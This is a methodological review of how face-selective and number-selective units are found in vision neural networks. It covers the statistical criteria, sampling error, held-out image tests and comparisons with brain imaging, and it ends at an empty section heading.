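Some researchers run an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which uses an omnibus F-test, before pairwise tests. A significant ANOVA does not show that a unit prefers faces, because a unit that responds only to scenes will also pass. If the unit must respond significantly more to faces than to each other category, the pairwise tests protect against false positives and the ANOVA adds little. If one significant pairwise difference is enough, the researcher has to correct for the number of comparisons.

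### The comparison categories define the claim

Even with the strictest rule, "face-selective" only means that a unit prefers faces to the categories in the localizer. The same label can therefore refer to different properties:

| Study | Categories that faces had to beat |
|---|---|
| Mehrer and colleagues | Places |
| Janini and Cichy | Objects and scenes |
| Prince and colleagues; Dipani and Ratan Murty | Bodies, scenes, objects, characters and scrambled images |
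| Xu and colleagues | 204 categories of objects, tested through the runner-up |

A unit that responds to people, animals or any foreground object could pass a test of faces against places. This affects how to interpret Mehrer and colleagues' finding that training on ecoset increased the share of face-selective units. They had expected this because ecoset includes categories of people. But photographs of people also show bodies and clothes, and a comparison with places cannot distinguish units that respond to faces from units that respond to people in general.

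The images in each category also affect which units are selected. In the localizer that Prince and colleagues used, "objects" meant only cars and guitars, so a unit could pass the test against objects without responding more to faces than to fruit or clocks. The second image set they used had a wider range of objects. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that two standard localizers selected very different units from the same networks, though the localizers also differed in other ways.

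A researcher can choose comparison categories to rule out a particular explanation. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) included scrambled faces, which keep small pieces of the face but destroy their arrangement. A unit that responds only to patches of skin or an eye should respond to these about as much as to whole faces. Adding many more kinds of furniture to the comparison would not test whether a unit responds only to such pieces.

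### Units with graded or mixed preferences

One objection to testing against every other category is that it discards units that may matter. Prince and colleagues describe a long-standing view in neuroscience that the brain represents categories in patterns of activity across many cells. On this view, low responses carry information too, as zeros do in a binary code. A unit that responds equally to faces and bodies might help distinguish people from furniture, while other units could separate faces from bodies.

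Dipani and Ratan Murty provide some evidence for this. They used network activations to predict activity in the human brain regions that prefer faces, bodies and scenes. Removing all the category-selective units from the network barely reduced prediction accuracy, while using only the selective units reduced it substantially. The units that failed the strict rule therefore contained most of the information useful for this task.

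Prince and colleagues reply that a group of units can contain information about a category without the network relying on it to recognize that category. They trained a classifier to identify 1,000 categories from a network's activations and penalized it for using many connections. About 85% of the connection weights fell close to zero, but accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. This shows that a small subset of units can be enough to recognize a category, but those units need not pass a test against every other category.

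Graded responses also matter among the units that pass. Janini and Cichy found an average correlation of 0.73 between the responses of face-selective units and those of the fusiform face area across 40 kinds of images. The correlation was still 0.59 when they left out faces. The units therefore resembled the brain region partly in how their responses varied across non-face images, and a yes-or-no label omits this information.

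Given these results, a paper should not treat the units that pass as the only ones involved with faces. But the results don't favor a pooled contrast, which also reduces a unit's responses to one number. A researcher interested in mixed preferences can report each unit's d for faces against every other category, or search directly for face-and-body units by requiring stronger responses to both faces and bodies than to scenes, objects and characters. A nonsignificant difference between faces and bodies would not prove that the unit responds equally to both, so the paper should give a confidence interval for that difference.

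### Why these units still need held-out images

All five tests use the selection set, so an unusual draw of face images that raises a unit's average for faces helps it in every comparison. Passing all five is therefore weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be. In three studies (Prince and colleagues; Janini and Cichy; Dipani and Ratan Murty), some units in untrained networks passed every comparison in the search, but their preferences did not reliably carry over to new images.

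The bias is usually largest for the category closest to faces. Suppose a unit has a true d of 0.6 for faces against bodies and 2.0 against each of the other categories, with 50 images per category. If it passes at p < 0.001, its measured d against bodies will average about 0.77, while its d against the other categories will be too high by less than 0.1. The strict rule was used mainly for the comparison with bodies, which the selection set measures least accurately.

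The held-out test therefore has to repeat the separate comparisons. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units that respond equally to faces and bodies and much less to everything else. About 10 will pass the separate comparisons at p < 0.001 by chance. On new images, those units would show no average preference for faces over bodies, but a pooled test would still find a strong preference for faces. Xu and colleagues confirmed their face-selective filters on another image set by comparing faces with tools. This checks that the filters respond more to faces than to one kind of object, but not that they respond more to faces than to the non-face category that drives them most.

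Averaging the candidates can hide the same problem. Janini and Cichy selected candidate units without images of bodies, then required the candidates' average response to faces on the held-out sets to exceed their average response to each of the other categories, including bodies. If 30% of the candidates responded equally to faces and bodies and the rest strongly preferred faces, the group would still pass. To find the 30%, a researcher has to test each candidate against each category on the held-out images.

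## Number-selective units: a finding that shrank as images were added

Many animals can judge roughly how many items are in view without counting them. Monkeys and crows have neurons that respond most to a particular number of items, such as four, and less and less to numbers further away. Some of these neurons appear in animals never trained on number. Researchers looked for number-selective units in networks trained only to recognize objects, to find out whether ordinary vision could produce such cells.

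Any picture of four dots also has a total area, a density and an outline, and these often change with the number of dots. The criterion for number selectivity therefore has to accept units that respond to number and reject units that respond to other properties of the pictures. A search for face-selective units does not have this difficulty.

### The 2019 result

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs of objects. They then showed it pictures of dots and recorded the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer (768 filters at 49 positions each). The pictures contained 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots, which makes 16 different numbers, in three stimulus sets:

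- a standard set, in which every dot had about the same radius
- a first control set, in which the total area of the dots and the average distance between them stayed constant
- a second control set, in which the dots had various shapes and the outline around the whole group was a pentagon of constant size for numbers above four

They used seven pictures for each combination of number and stimulus set, called a cell, or 336 in all. This matched the sample sizes in experiments on monkeys.

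For each unit, they ran a two-way ANOVA. This divides the variation in a unit's activation into variation between numbers, variation between stimulus sets, an interaction (the effect of number differing from one set to another) and a residual, which is the variation among pictures in the same cell. An F statistic compares each of the first three with the residual:

F = (SS_effect / df_effect) / (SS_residual / df_residual)

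SS is the sum of squares, a measure of variation. The degrees of freedom (df) are 15 for number, 2 for stimulus set, 30 for the interaction and 288 for the residual. A unit counted as number-selective if, at p < 0.01, number had a significant effect and neither stimulus set nor the interaction did.

By this rule, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective. Nasr and colleagues point out that about 10% of neurons are number-selective in animals with no training on number. They grouped the units by preferred number, the one that produced the highest average activation, and plotted each group's average response. These tuning curves looked much like those of monkey neurons, with a peak at the preferred number, a gradual decline on either side and a broader peak for larger numbers. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can arise as a by-product of learning to see objects.

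### Fewer units with more pictures

A year later, Zhang and Wu repeated the search with 5 to 100 pictures per cell (*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2% at 20 pictures per cell, and to zero at 80. They argued that 336 pictures were far too few for a search through 37,632 units, and that the original finding was incorrect.

Zhang and Wu also gave the same network random weights and showed it the original number of pictures. This untrained network had more number-selective units (12.8%) than the trained one, and their tuning curves also resembled those of monkey neurons. The share of these units also fell rapidly as they added pictures.

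The result was different in a third network of the same design, which Zhang and Wu trained to classify the number of dots using pictures from all three stimulus sets. It classified 95.6% of new pictures of the same kind correctly. Number-selective units made up 68.4% of the network, and still about 60% with 100 pictures per cell.

Zhang and Wu thought the result from the untrained network was absurd and took it as proof that the method was faulty, but other researchers treated a similar result as a discovery. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took a trained AlexNet and shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer. This destroys what the filters have learned but keeps the overall distribution of weights. They reported number-selective units in the shuffled network and published the full study in 2021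 as *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues). In a summary, their university, KAIST, concludes that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of a layered network without learning.

### How many units would pass by chance

If the 3,601 units were simply the result of chance, the count should match what the rule would give in a layer where no unit responds to number or to stimulus set. Such a unit has a 1% chance of showing a significant effect of number and a 99% chance of avoiding each of the other two effects. The chance of meeting all three conditions is

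0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0098

or about 370 of the 37,632 units. Both 9.6% and 12.8% are about ten times as high or more.

A reviewer whose report NeurIPS published with Zhang and Wu's paper notes that the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and estimates that 1% of the units identified as number-selective are false positives. Up to about 370 of the 3,601, or roughly 10%, could be false positives, because the 1% rate applies to the units without any effect rather than to the units that pass.

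Shared filters make the count vary more. But even if all 49 units of a filter always passed or failed together, the share of units that pass would typically vary by only about 0.4 percentage points around 1%, provided the filters were independent. ANOVA also assumes that activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every cell, which is often untrue in networks. This could push the false-positive rate above 1%, but a tenfold increase would be surprising.

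Zhang and Wu's own results are even harder to explain by chance. Adding pictures does not change the false-positive rate, so in a layer where no unit had a real effect, about 370 units would still pass at 80 pictures per cell, but Zhang and Wu found none. Something about the larger sample must have removed units, including most of those that would have passed by chance.

### Why more pictures remove units

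The likely cause is the requirement that two of the three effects be non-significant. As the sample grows, smaller effects become significant, so a unit is more likely to pass the condition on number but also more likely to fail the other two.

The table gives the cutoff for each condition as a share of variation, which is the effect's sum of squares divided by the total of the effect and residual sums of squares.

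| Pictures per cell | Number must explain at least | Stimulus set must explain less than | The interaction must explain less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.9% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A unit can pass with seven pictures per cell even if the effect of number differs considerably between the three stimulus sets, but with 80 pictures it has to respond almost identically to all three.

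The next table shows how often different kinds of unit would meet all three conditions. A weak effect of number explains about 4% of the variation, a strong one about 14%, and a slight effect of stimulus set about 1%.

| Unit | 7 per cell | 20 per cell | 80 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weak effect of number only | 33% | 95% | 98% |
| Strong effect of number only | 98% | 98% | 98% |
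| Strong effect of number, slight effect of stimulus set | 83% | 41% | Under 0.1% |

If the layer had many units that responded purely to number, adding pictures would have revealed more of them. One would expect the count to fall towards zero if the units respond to number, or to something closely related to it, but their responses also differ a little between stimulus sets.

The total length of the dots' edges is one such property. In the standard set, it rises from about 44 pixels for one dot to about 1,320 for thirty. In the first control set, where the dots get smaller as their number increases, it rises from about 123 pixels to 673. A unit that responds most to about 500 pixels of edge will therefore seem to prefer 11 dots in the standard set and 17 in the control set. This shift is an interaction between number and stimulus set, and seven pictures per cell may well be too few to detect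 it. The unit would then count as number-selective, though it would probably be rejected with 80 pictures per cell.

The small number of images therefore only partly explains the original result. It probably let in a few hundred false positives, but it mainly let in units with real responses that were not purely to number. Zhang and Wu are right that the trained network has no units that meet the criterion when the test is sensitive, but their results do not show that the original 3,601 units were unaffected by the number of dots.

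### How well this explanation fits the other results

The network that Zhang and Wu trained on number fits the explanation. They trained it to give the same answer for all three stimulus sets, so stimulus set should have only a very small effect on many of its units, and most of them still passed at 100 pictures per cell. But passing does not mean that those units represent number in the abstract. When Zhang and Wu let the dots vary 50% more in size than in training, the network's accuracy ranged from 95% for one dot to 36% for thirty.

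In a later study, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), two of the original researchers, Nasr and Nieder, searched for units selective for zero to four dots, using 40 pictures per cell. They found that 10.47% of units were number-selective. This seems at first to contradict Zhang and Wu, whose results would suggest less than 2% at that sample size.

But Nasr and Nieder's study is a weak test of what happens with a large sample. With five numbers and three stimulus sets, 40 pictures per cell is only 600 in total. The power to detect an effect of stimulus set depends mainly on the total, and Zhang and Wu used 960 pictures at 20 per cell and 3,840 at 80. Nasr and Nieder also added random noise to the output of every convolutional unit, because otherwise the blank picture for zero would have produced the same activation each time. The noise increases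 the residual, which makes a slight effect of stimulus set harder to detect. The blank picture is also the same in all three sets, so a fifth of the cells can differ between sets only through the noise.

Nasr and Nieder also examined the untrained network with 100 sets of random weights and found that, on average, 16.91% of units were number-selective. The high share in Zhang and Wu's untrained network was therefore not peculiar to one set of weights. The untrained units were less consistent than the trained ones, and their preferences clustered at the lowest and highest numbers, as they would if activation simply rose or fell with the amount in the picture.

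A researcher could test the explanation more directly by measuring the 3,601 units again with 80 pictures per cell and counting how many fail each condition. Zhang and Wu's account would be correct if most of the units had lost the effect of number. If most kept it but now also showed a significant effect of stimulus set or a significant interaction, the non-significance requirement would be responsible. Zhang and Wu report only the share of units that met all three conditions.

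They also do not report effect sizes, as the same NeurIPS review points out. A better criterion would set a minimum size for the effect of number and a maximum for the other two, and require confidence intervals to lie within those limits. Adding pictures would then make the classification more accurate without changing its meaning.

### Tuning curves and new pictures

The resemblance to monkey neurons depends on tuning curves, and Nasr and colleagues calculated these from the same 336 pictures they had used to select the units and assign their preferred numbers. Nasr and Nieder did the same with their 600 pictures. A peak at the preferred number would therefore appear even in random data. The gradual decline on either side would not, but it could reflect visual similarity rather than number, because pictures with 8 and 10 dots look alike in many other ways.

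The original study came closest to a held-out measurement in a matching task. Nasr and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of the number-selective units to decide whether two pictures had the same number of dots. They used 4,800 newly made pictures for training and another 4,800 for testing, and the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also plotted the units' average activation against the distance between the number shown and each unit's preferred number.

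When the classifier was wrong, activation for the preferred number was 91% of its level in correct trials. Nasr and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence that the tuning matters for performance. However, it is unclear from their description which pictures they used to assign the preferred numbers. If they used the correct trials, selection would have inflated the peak only in those trials, so activation would be somewhat lower in the error trials anyway. In either case, the error trials did not determine the preferences. The 91% level therefore suggests that the preferences largely carry over to new pictures, as long as activation for distant numbers was much lower.

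An 81% success rate on new pictures also shows that the selected units together contain information about number, but not that they contain more than other units do, because the classifier received input only from the selected units. Nasr and Nieder's silencing test has a similar limit. Switching off the units tuned to zero made a classifier worse at recognizing blank pictures, while switching off equally many units tuned to other numbers did not. But they had trained that classifier only on number-selective units, so it could not have relied on the rest of the layer.

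A proper held-out test would use one set of dot pictures to find each unit's preferred number and another to plot its tuning curve. Up to about 370 false positives would lose their peaks, and the remaining peaks would have the right height. Repeating the ANOVA rule on the new pictures would be less useful, because a unit with a slight effect of stimulus set could pass one time and fail the next. It would be better to compare the sizes of the three effects.

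Even a clear result would not settle whether the units respond to number. A unit that responds to edge length would keep its preference in new pictures from the same program, just as the brightness unit kept its preference in new photographs from the same studio.

### Pictures of everyday objects

In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) replaced the dots with computer-generated scenes of everyday objects such as bottles, milk cartons and donuts. They trained networks with the 2019 study's design to recognize the objects, to classify their number, or to do both. They then searched each network for number-selective units, using the same ANOVA rule and 16,000 pictures, 1,000 for each number.

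Their three stimulus sets differed more than the dot pictures had. In one, the objects shrank as their number increased, to keep the total area constant. Another showed the same objects without this adjustment, and the third showed ten objects that the networks had never seen.

| Training | Number-selective units | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |
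| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

The two networks trained on number still classified it fairly well. On new pictures like those in training, they scored 0.64 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect and guessing among 16 numbers gives about 0.06. Brandes and colleagues conclude that the networks represent number in patterns of activity across many units rather than in single units tuned to it.

The study clearly shows that a network can classify number with hardly any units that pass this rule, but it gives weaker evidence that units tuned to number are absent. All three shares are below the 1% that units without any effects would produce, so most of the layer must have failed because of detectable effects of stimulus set or interactions. Such effects are expected in a sample this large when one stimulus set contains different objects from the others. A unit could respond much more to four objects than to ten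 in every set and still fail because it responds slightly more to bottles.

The ranking of the three networks is another reason to doubt that the count of number-selective units measures number sense. The network trained only on objects had the most such units, but Brandes and colleagues found that classifiers trained on its layers identified number poorly.

*Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* (2026) applied the same kind of rule to the position of an item in a sequence, with a cutoff of p < 0.05, and found 345 selective units. At that cutoff, a unit with no effects has about a 4.5% chance of passing. About 1,700 units would pass by chance in a layer as large as the one Nasr and colleagues searched, so a count of 345 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the layer and of each effect.

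Brandes and colleagues also describe a study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) that came closer to an independent test of the original units. Chapalain and colleagues identified number-selective units with dot pictures, but could not decode the number of objects in realistic pictures from those units' activations better than chance. When they left the number-selective units out, they could decode number better from an object-trained network. The network therefore contained information about number, but that information did not come from the units selected with dot pictures.

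The units may respond to a cue in the dot pictures, or they may respond to number only in simple displays. In either case, they do not fit the original description of abstract number detectors. Chapalain and colleagues also used only six widely spaced numbers. Brandes and colleagues suggest this may be why an object-trained network did better in that study than in theirs.

### What the count leaves out

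Another concern in the NeurIPS review was that number sense is an ability of the whole network, so a larger share of selective units need not mean a better sense of number. Several later studies therefore examined the layer as a whole. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that number-selective units were not critical to how the network represents number. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) compared a trained AlexNet with an untrained one on photographs of real scenes, and attributed the trained network's coding of number across groups of units to its experience with natural pictures.

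*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both number-selective units and the ability to compare numbers in AlexNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, 7.7% of units were number-selective before training and 5.7% afterwards, though the remaining units were more sharply tuned. A classifier that used the whole layer to decide which of two pictures had more dots was right 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% afterwards.

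Cho and colleagues then gave the classifier a harder task: choosing which of two pictures of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. In the difficult pairs, the correct picture had fewer white dots, so a classifier that relied on their number would choose wrongly. Accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained network, even though the trained network had fewer number-selective units.

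## Face-selective units in untrained networks: a dispute about held-out images

Researchers have also disagreed about whether untrained networks contain face-selective units. Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that they do, and suggested that the random wiring of a young brain could produce a crude preference for faces before the animal has seen any. Three later studies also found candidate units in untrained networks, but these did not reliably keep their preference when the researchers changed the pictures. The four studies searched for units in similar ways and differed more in how they tested them afterwards.

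### The 2021 result

Baek and colleagues gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them grayscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the six classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and placed each item on a scrambled background. Of the 260 pictures in each class, they randomly chose 200 to search for face-selective units and set the other 60 aside.

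Their Methods section defines a face-selective unit as one with a significantly higher mean response to faces than to images in "any non-face class" (rank-sum test, p < 0.001, uncorrected). This most naturally means that the response to faces had to be significantly higher than the response to each class separately, although elsewhere the article describes the comparison only as faces against non-face images. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) in the fifth convolutional layer met this definition. The share was 0.49% in the third layer and 0.008% in the first.

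Stimulus sampling error would produce far fewer than 250 selective units. If every unit responded equally to faces and one other class, and much less to the rest, about 22 would pass by chance. If every unit responded equally to all classes, the expected number would be well below one. All 100 networks were tested on the same pictures, so an unusual sample of faces could have raised the count in every network at once. But even with an expected count of 22, the chance of reaching 250 is under 9%. Most of the 250 units therefore probably responded to a real difference between the faces and the other pictures in this collection.

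The researchers then tested the units on four sets of faces not used in the search: 50 unused faces from the original collection, 16 from research on monkeys, 50 from a large database of photographs of people, and 50 made by a computer program. The units responded more to each set than to non-face images. In the weakest comparison, the response to a new face was higher than the response to a non-face image about 73% of the time.

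This retest pooled the non-face images, and the article does not state that those images were new. Reusing the search images would probably bias the comparison only slightly, because sampling error explains so few of the units. It matters more that three of the four face sets came from outside the original collection, which supplied the non-face images in the search. If that collection also supplied the non-face images in the retest, a unit that responds to high contrast or large items could respond more to the new pictures whatever they showed. New images of chairs and hands from the same sources as the new faces would have controlled for this.

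In a separate experiment, Baek and colleagues took 60 images per class that had not been used to select the units, trained a classifier to tell faces from non-faces on 40 of them, and tested it on the other 20. The classifier did about as well with the activations of 465 face-selective units as with those of all 43,264 units, and better than with those of 465 units that preferred no class. This is good evidence that the units' responses generalize to new images from the same collection.

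Some of the article's other evidence is less independent of the search. The researchers compared the units' selectivity with a control made by shuffling the responses of units they had already selected. Unless they measured selectivity on new images, even false positives would have scored higher than this control, because the shuffle did not repeat the search. They also reconstructed the picture that would activate each unit most, and these pictures looked like faces. But a unit chosen for its response to 200 faces will tend to respond most to a picture that resembles what those faces share, and the researchers scored the resemblance against the same 200 faces.

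In this analysis, Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other objects: 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands, compared with 465 for faces. Among 1,000 classes of photographs, they found selective units for 39. Classes whose pictures produced similar patterns of activation tended to have more of these units (a correlation of 0.59). They conclude that random networks can produce selectivity for objects with a simple, consistent shape, and that faces may be one example.

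### Three studies with a second image set

Prince and colleagues ran their localizer on an untrained AlexNet as a control. In fc6, the first layer after the convolutional ones, 14.6% of the untrained units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. These percentages cover all four categories, so the share of face-selective units was smaller. The average t was 6.6 in the untrained layer and 13.4 in the trained one.

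They then repeated the t-tests with 80 colour pictures per category and compared each unit's new t-values with its old ones. Units kept their preferences in the trained network but not in the untrained one. Prince and colleagues concluded that a network needs training to develop reliable selectivity for these categories.

Janini and Cichy searched eight ResNet-50 networks for face-selective units. The networks were trained on photographs without category labels, to give similar responses to altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers collected 300 pictures per category and used half for the search. A candidate unit had to respond more to faces than to objects and more to faces than to scenes, each at p < 0.001. They then tested the candidates on two outside image sets, the colour pictures from Prince and colleagues and a grayscale fMRI localizer.

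In the final layer examined, 3.6% of units were face-selective candidates and 3.2% were scene-selective candidates. In all eight networks, the face candidates responded more strongly on average to faces than to any other category in the outside sets (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). Candidates from earlier layers of the same networks failed this test, as did candidates from an untrained ResNet-50.

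Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 trained networks and 20 untrained ones (four designs, each with five sets of random weights). They selected candidate units with t > 7 against every other category, then tested them on four categories of the same colour pictures. Every trained network met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes, but no untrained network met it for all three. They report in their Methods that several untrained networks had no units above the cutoff, which implies that others had some.

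When the researchers lowered the cutoff to t > 3, they found candidates in all the untrained networks. The preferences did not consistently carry over to the colour pictures, though they may have done so in some networks or for some categories.

| Study | Untrained networks | Search images per category | Smallest measured d that passes | Images for the second test | Did untrained units keep their preference? |
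|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 100 AlexNets | 200 | About 0.34 | Four sets of new faces | Yes, against pooled non-faces |
| Prince and colleagues | One AlexNet | 288 | Depends on the layer (FDR) | Colour set, 80 per category | No |
| Janini and Cichy | One ResNet-50 | 150 | About 0.38 | The same colour set and a grayscale set | No |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | 20, of four designs | 288 | 0.58 at t > 7, 0.25 at t > 3 | The same colour set | Not consistently |

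The three negative results are not fully independent, because all three studies used the same colour pictures. Any peculiarity of those pictures that random filters are sensitive to would have affected all three. Prince and colleagues also searched with the same grayscale localizer as Dipani and Ratan Murty, and Janini and Cichy used it as their second outside set. Janini and Cichy provide the most independent evidence, because they searched with their own pictures and tested on two other sets.

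### Which differences could explain the disagreement

Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement about whether such units exist. A unit with a measured d of 0.4 would have passed the 2021 search but fallen well short of t > 7, so the same layer could have hundreds of face-selective units by one rule and none by the other.

It does not explain why the preferences failed to carry over. The untrained units that Prince and colleagues found had an average t of 6.6 with 288 images per category, or a d of about 0.55, which is well above the 2021 cutoff. If these preferences had carried over in full, the average unit would have had a t of about 3.5 on the 80 colour pictures per category.

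These preferences were also unlikely to be mainly sampling error. If no unit in the layer had distinguished the categories, a search that controls the FDR would usually have found no selective units, but this one selected 14.6% of the layer. As in the 2021 study, the units must have responded to a real difference between the categories in the search images.

All four searches used a similar comparison rule, but the retests did not. Baek and colleagues compared new faces with all non-face images pooled together, while the later studies compared faces with each category separately. A group of untrained units that responded about equally to faces and bodies could pass the pooled test and fail the separate comparisons. The published results do not show how often this happened, but running the pooled test on the later studies' untrained units would.

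Averaging over units probably did not cause the failures, since averaging usually makes a retest easier to pass. Prince and colleagues compared units one by one and also found that preferences in untrained networks did not carry over.

The random weights are also an unlikely cause. Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, drew them from two kinds of distribution, and found about the same number of face-selective units.

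That leaves the images. The studies tested untrained units in different situations:

| Retest of untrained units | New images from the collection used in the search | Images from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| New faces against pooled non-faces | Passed (Baek and colleagues) | Passed, but perhaps only the faces were new (Baek and colleagues) |
| Faces against each other category | No result reported | Failed or inconsistent (the three later studies) |

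The left column tests for sampling error, and the lower right cell also tests for cues specific to one image set. The results therefore conflict less than the conclusions do. Untrained units may respond to a feature that separates faces from other things in one controlled image set. They would then still prefer faces in new images from that set, but could lose that preference when the background, colour and choice of objects change.

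Janini and Cichy's results for the early layers of trained networks fit this explanation. Candidate units in those layers failed in the same way as those in untrained networks. Units in early layers tend to respond to simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, which can separate faces from objects in one set of pictures but not in another.

A failure on the colour pictures could also mean that a unit has a real but narrow preference, for example for faces in grayscale. Janini and Cichy's trained networks had an advantage on these pictures because they had learned to respond similarly to a photograph and to copies of it with altered or removed colour. An untrained network has had no chance to learn this tolerance.

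Researchers could separate these explanations with the images they already have. They could split the grayscale localizer in half, use one half to find face-selective units in untrained networks, and use the other to test those units against every category. They could then show the units that passed the colour pictures converted to grayscale, first with their backgrounds unchanged and then on scrambled backgrounds. If the preference for faces returned as soon as the colour was removed, it was limited to grayscale images. If it returned only after the scrambled backgrounds were added, the units were probably responding to how the items stood out from those backgrounds.

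The disagreement is partly about what counts as face selectivity. Baek and colleagues describe the untrained preference as primitive and expect experience to refine it. They cite evidence that infant primates prefer to look at face-like objects and that monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face-selective regions. A crude preference for a certain arrangement of light and dark might explain the infants' behaviour even if it did not appear with every image set. But to be useful, it would have to work on the faces an infant sees, which vary in lighting, distance and background at least as much as these pictures do.

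### What an untrained network controls for

The dispute affects how researchers should use untrained networks as a control. Even without training, a network's filters add up light and dark areas and its layers combine the results, so some units will respond more to any category that differs from the others in brightness, outline or texture. Selective units in an untrained network therefore show how much a search can find because of the images and the network's design, whereas shuffling the category labels shows how much it finds because of sampling error.

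In fc6, 14.6% of units are face-selective in the untrained network and 35.7% are in the trained one. The first figure should not be treated as a false-positive rate for the second. Subtracting it would assume that training keeps the original face-selective units and adds more, but training could replace all of them.

Training does not always increase the number of face-selective units. Baek and colleagues found 4,267 in their untrained networks and 3,561 after training on ordinary photographs, much as some searches for number-selective units found more of them before training. When they added the study's own face images to the training set as an extra class, the count was 3,585 and the units were more selective than before training. Some of the increase in selectivity may reflect familiarity with those particular faces. A control based on the number of units could therefore make a trained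 network look worse than an untrained one, while a second image set, or a measure of how strong the preferences are, could show the opposite.

Untrained networks can also match brain activity surprisingly well. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), a study of four learning rules, an untrained network matched activity in the primary visual cortex better than every trained version in two of the participants. Its lead over the standard training method was 0.033 in one person and 0.052 in the other, on a correlation scale. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces this result to how the activations are rescaled before the comparison.

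Prince and colleagues found that an untrained network's selective units were much worse than a trained network's at predicting activity in 11 brain regions that prefer particular categories. This is closer to what one would expect from an untrained control.

### A different localizer finds different units

A preference that carries over to new pictures may still be weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* used some runs of a localizer to find 339 face-selective units and other runs to measure them. Their preference for faces over all other categories had a t of 27.4 across units, but a d′ of only 0.36. If activations are normally distributed, a random face would produce a higher activation than a random picture from the other categories only about 60% of the time. The large t shows that the average preference over the 339 units is above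 zero, and it overstates the evidence for this if neighbouring units respond alike.

Units can also keep their preference on held-out images even though another localizer would have selected different units. Dipani and Ratan Murty repeated their search in the trained networks with frames from a set of colour videos and measured how much the two lists of selected units overlapped. For comparison, they split each localizer's images in half 50 times and measured the overlap between the units selected with each half. The overlap between localizers was reliably lower than the overlap within a single localizer.

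This comparison is good because some disagreement between lists is inevitable, but it is not perfectly even. If the cutoff stayed at t = 7, a unit needed a measured d of about 0.82 to pass with half of the images, compared with 0.58 with all of them. The half-lists would then be shorter and less stable, which works against the researchers' conclusion. But the researchers took five frames from each video, so a random split would often put frames from the same video in both halves and make the half-lists agree too well.

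Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that selectivity in current networks relies heavily on the features of the pictures used to find it. They recommend that researchers repeat their analyses with a second localizer and report whether the conclusions hold. The units from the grayscale localizer kept their average preference on the colour pictures, so the result does not mean that the units from either list are false positives. But researchers who make a claim about a network's "face-selective units" need to say which localizer found them.

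### Comparing units and brain regions picture by picture

Even if many different groups of units prefer faces, they may not respond like the brain's face regions in other ways. To test this, Dipani and Ratan Murty made two comparisons using fMRI recordings from eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs three times.

For the univariate comparison, the researchers averaged the response to each photograph over all face-selective units in a network, did the same for all face-selective voxels in a person's fusiform face area, and correlated the two lists of 515 averages. A high correlation means the photographs that activate the units most also activate the brain region most.

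The multivariate comparison uses the pattern of responses across units or voxels. For each of the 132,355 pairs among the 515 photographs, the researchers measured how different the two patterns were, then correlated the differences in the network with those in the brain. The same photographs can rank as most face-like in both systems even when the systems differ in which faces produce similar patterns.

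They also needed to know how high these correlations could be. Repeated scans of the same person differ because of noise, so they divided each correlation by a factor based on reliability:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of system 1 × reliability of system 2)

A deterministic network has a reliability of 1. After this correction, the median univariate correlation between two people was 0.98 for the fusiform face area, 0.99 for a body-selective region and 1.01 for the parahippocampal place area. (Values can slightly exceed 1 because reliability is an estimate.) The researchers' best-scoring network fell short of the match between people by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. In the multivariate comparison, the corresponding gaps were 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75.

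The correction has a large effect on these gaps. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, reports median univariate correlations of 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people, a gap of 0.15. These appear to be uncorrected values. If two people would agree perfectly without noise, a correlation of 0.71 implies a reliability of about 0.71 for each. Correcting the correlation between people divides it by 0.71 and gives 1. Correcting the correlation with a network divides it by √0.71, about 0.84, and gives 0.66. The gap grows from 0.15 to 0.34 because the correlation between people is lowered by noise in both people's data, while the correlation with a network is lowered by noise in only one person's.

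The corrected gap is the better measure of how much the systems differ, provided the reliability estimates are sound. The gap remained at every combination of cutoffs, and when the researchers used other brain regions or the video localizer. When they picked units directly for their similarity to individual voxels on a separate set of photographs, those units still did not match the brain region as well as other people's brains did.

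### Exploring on one set and confirming on another

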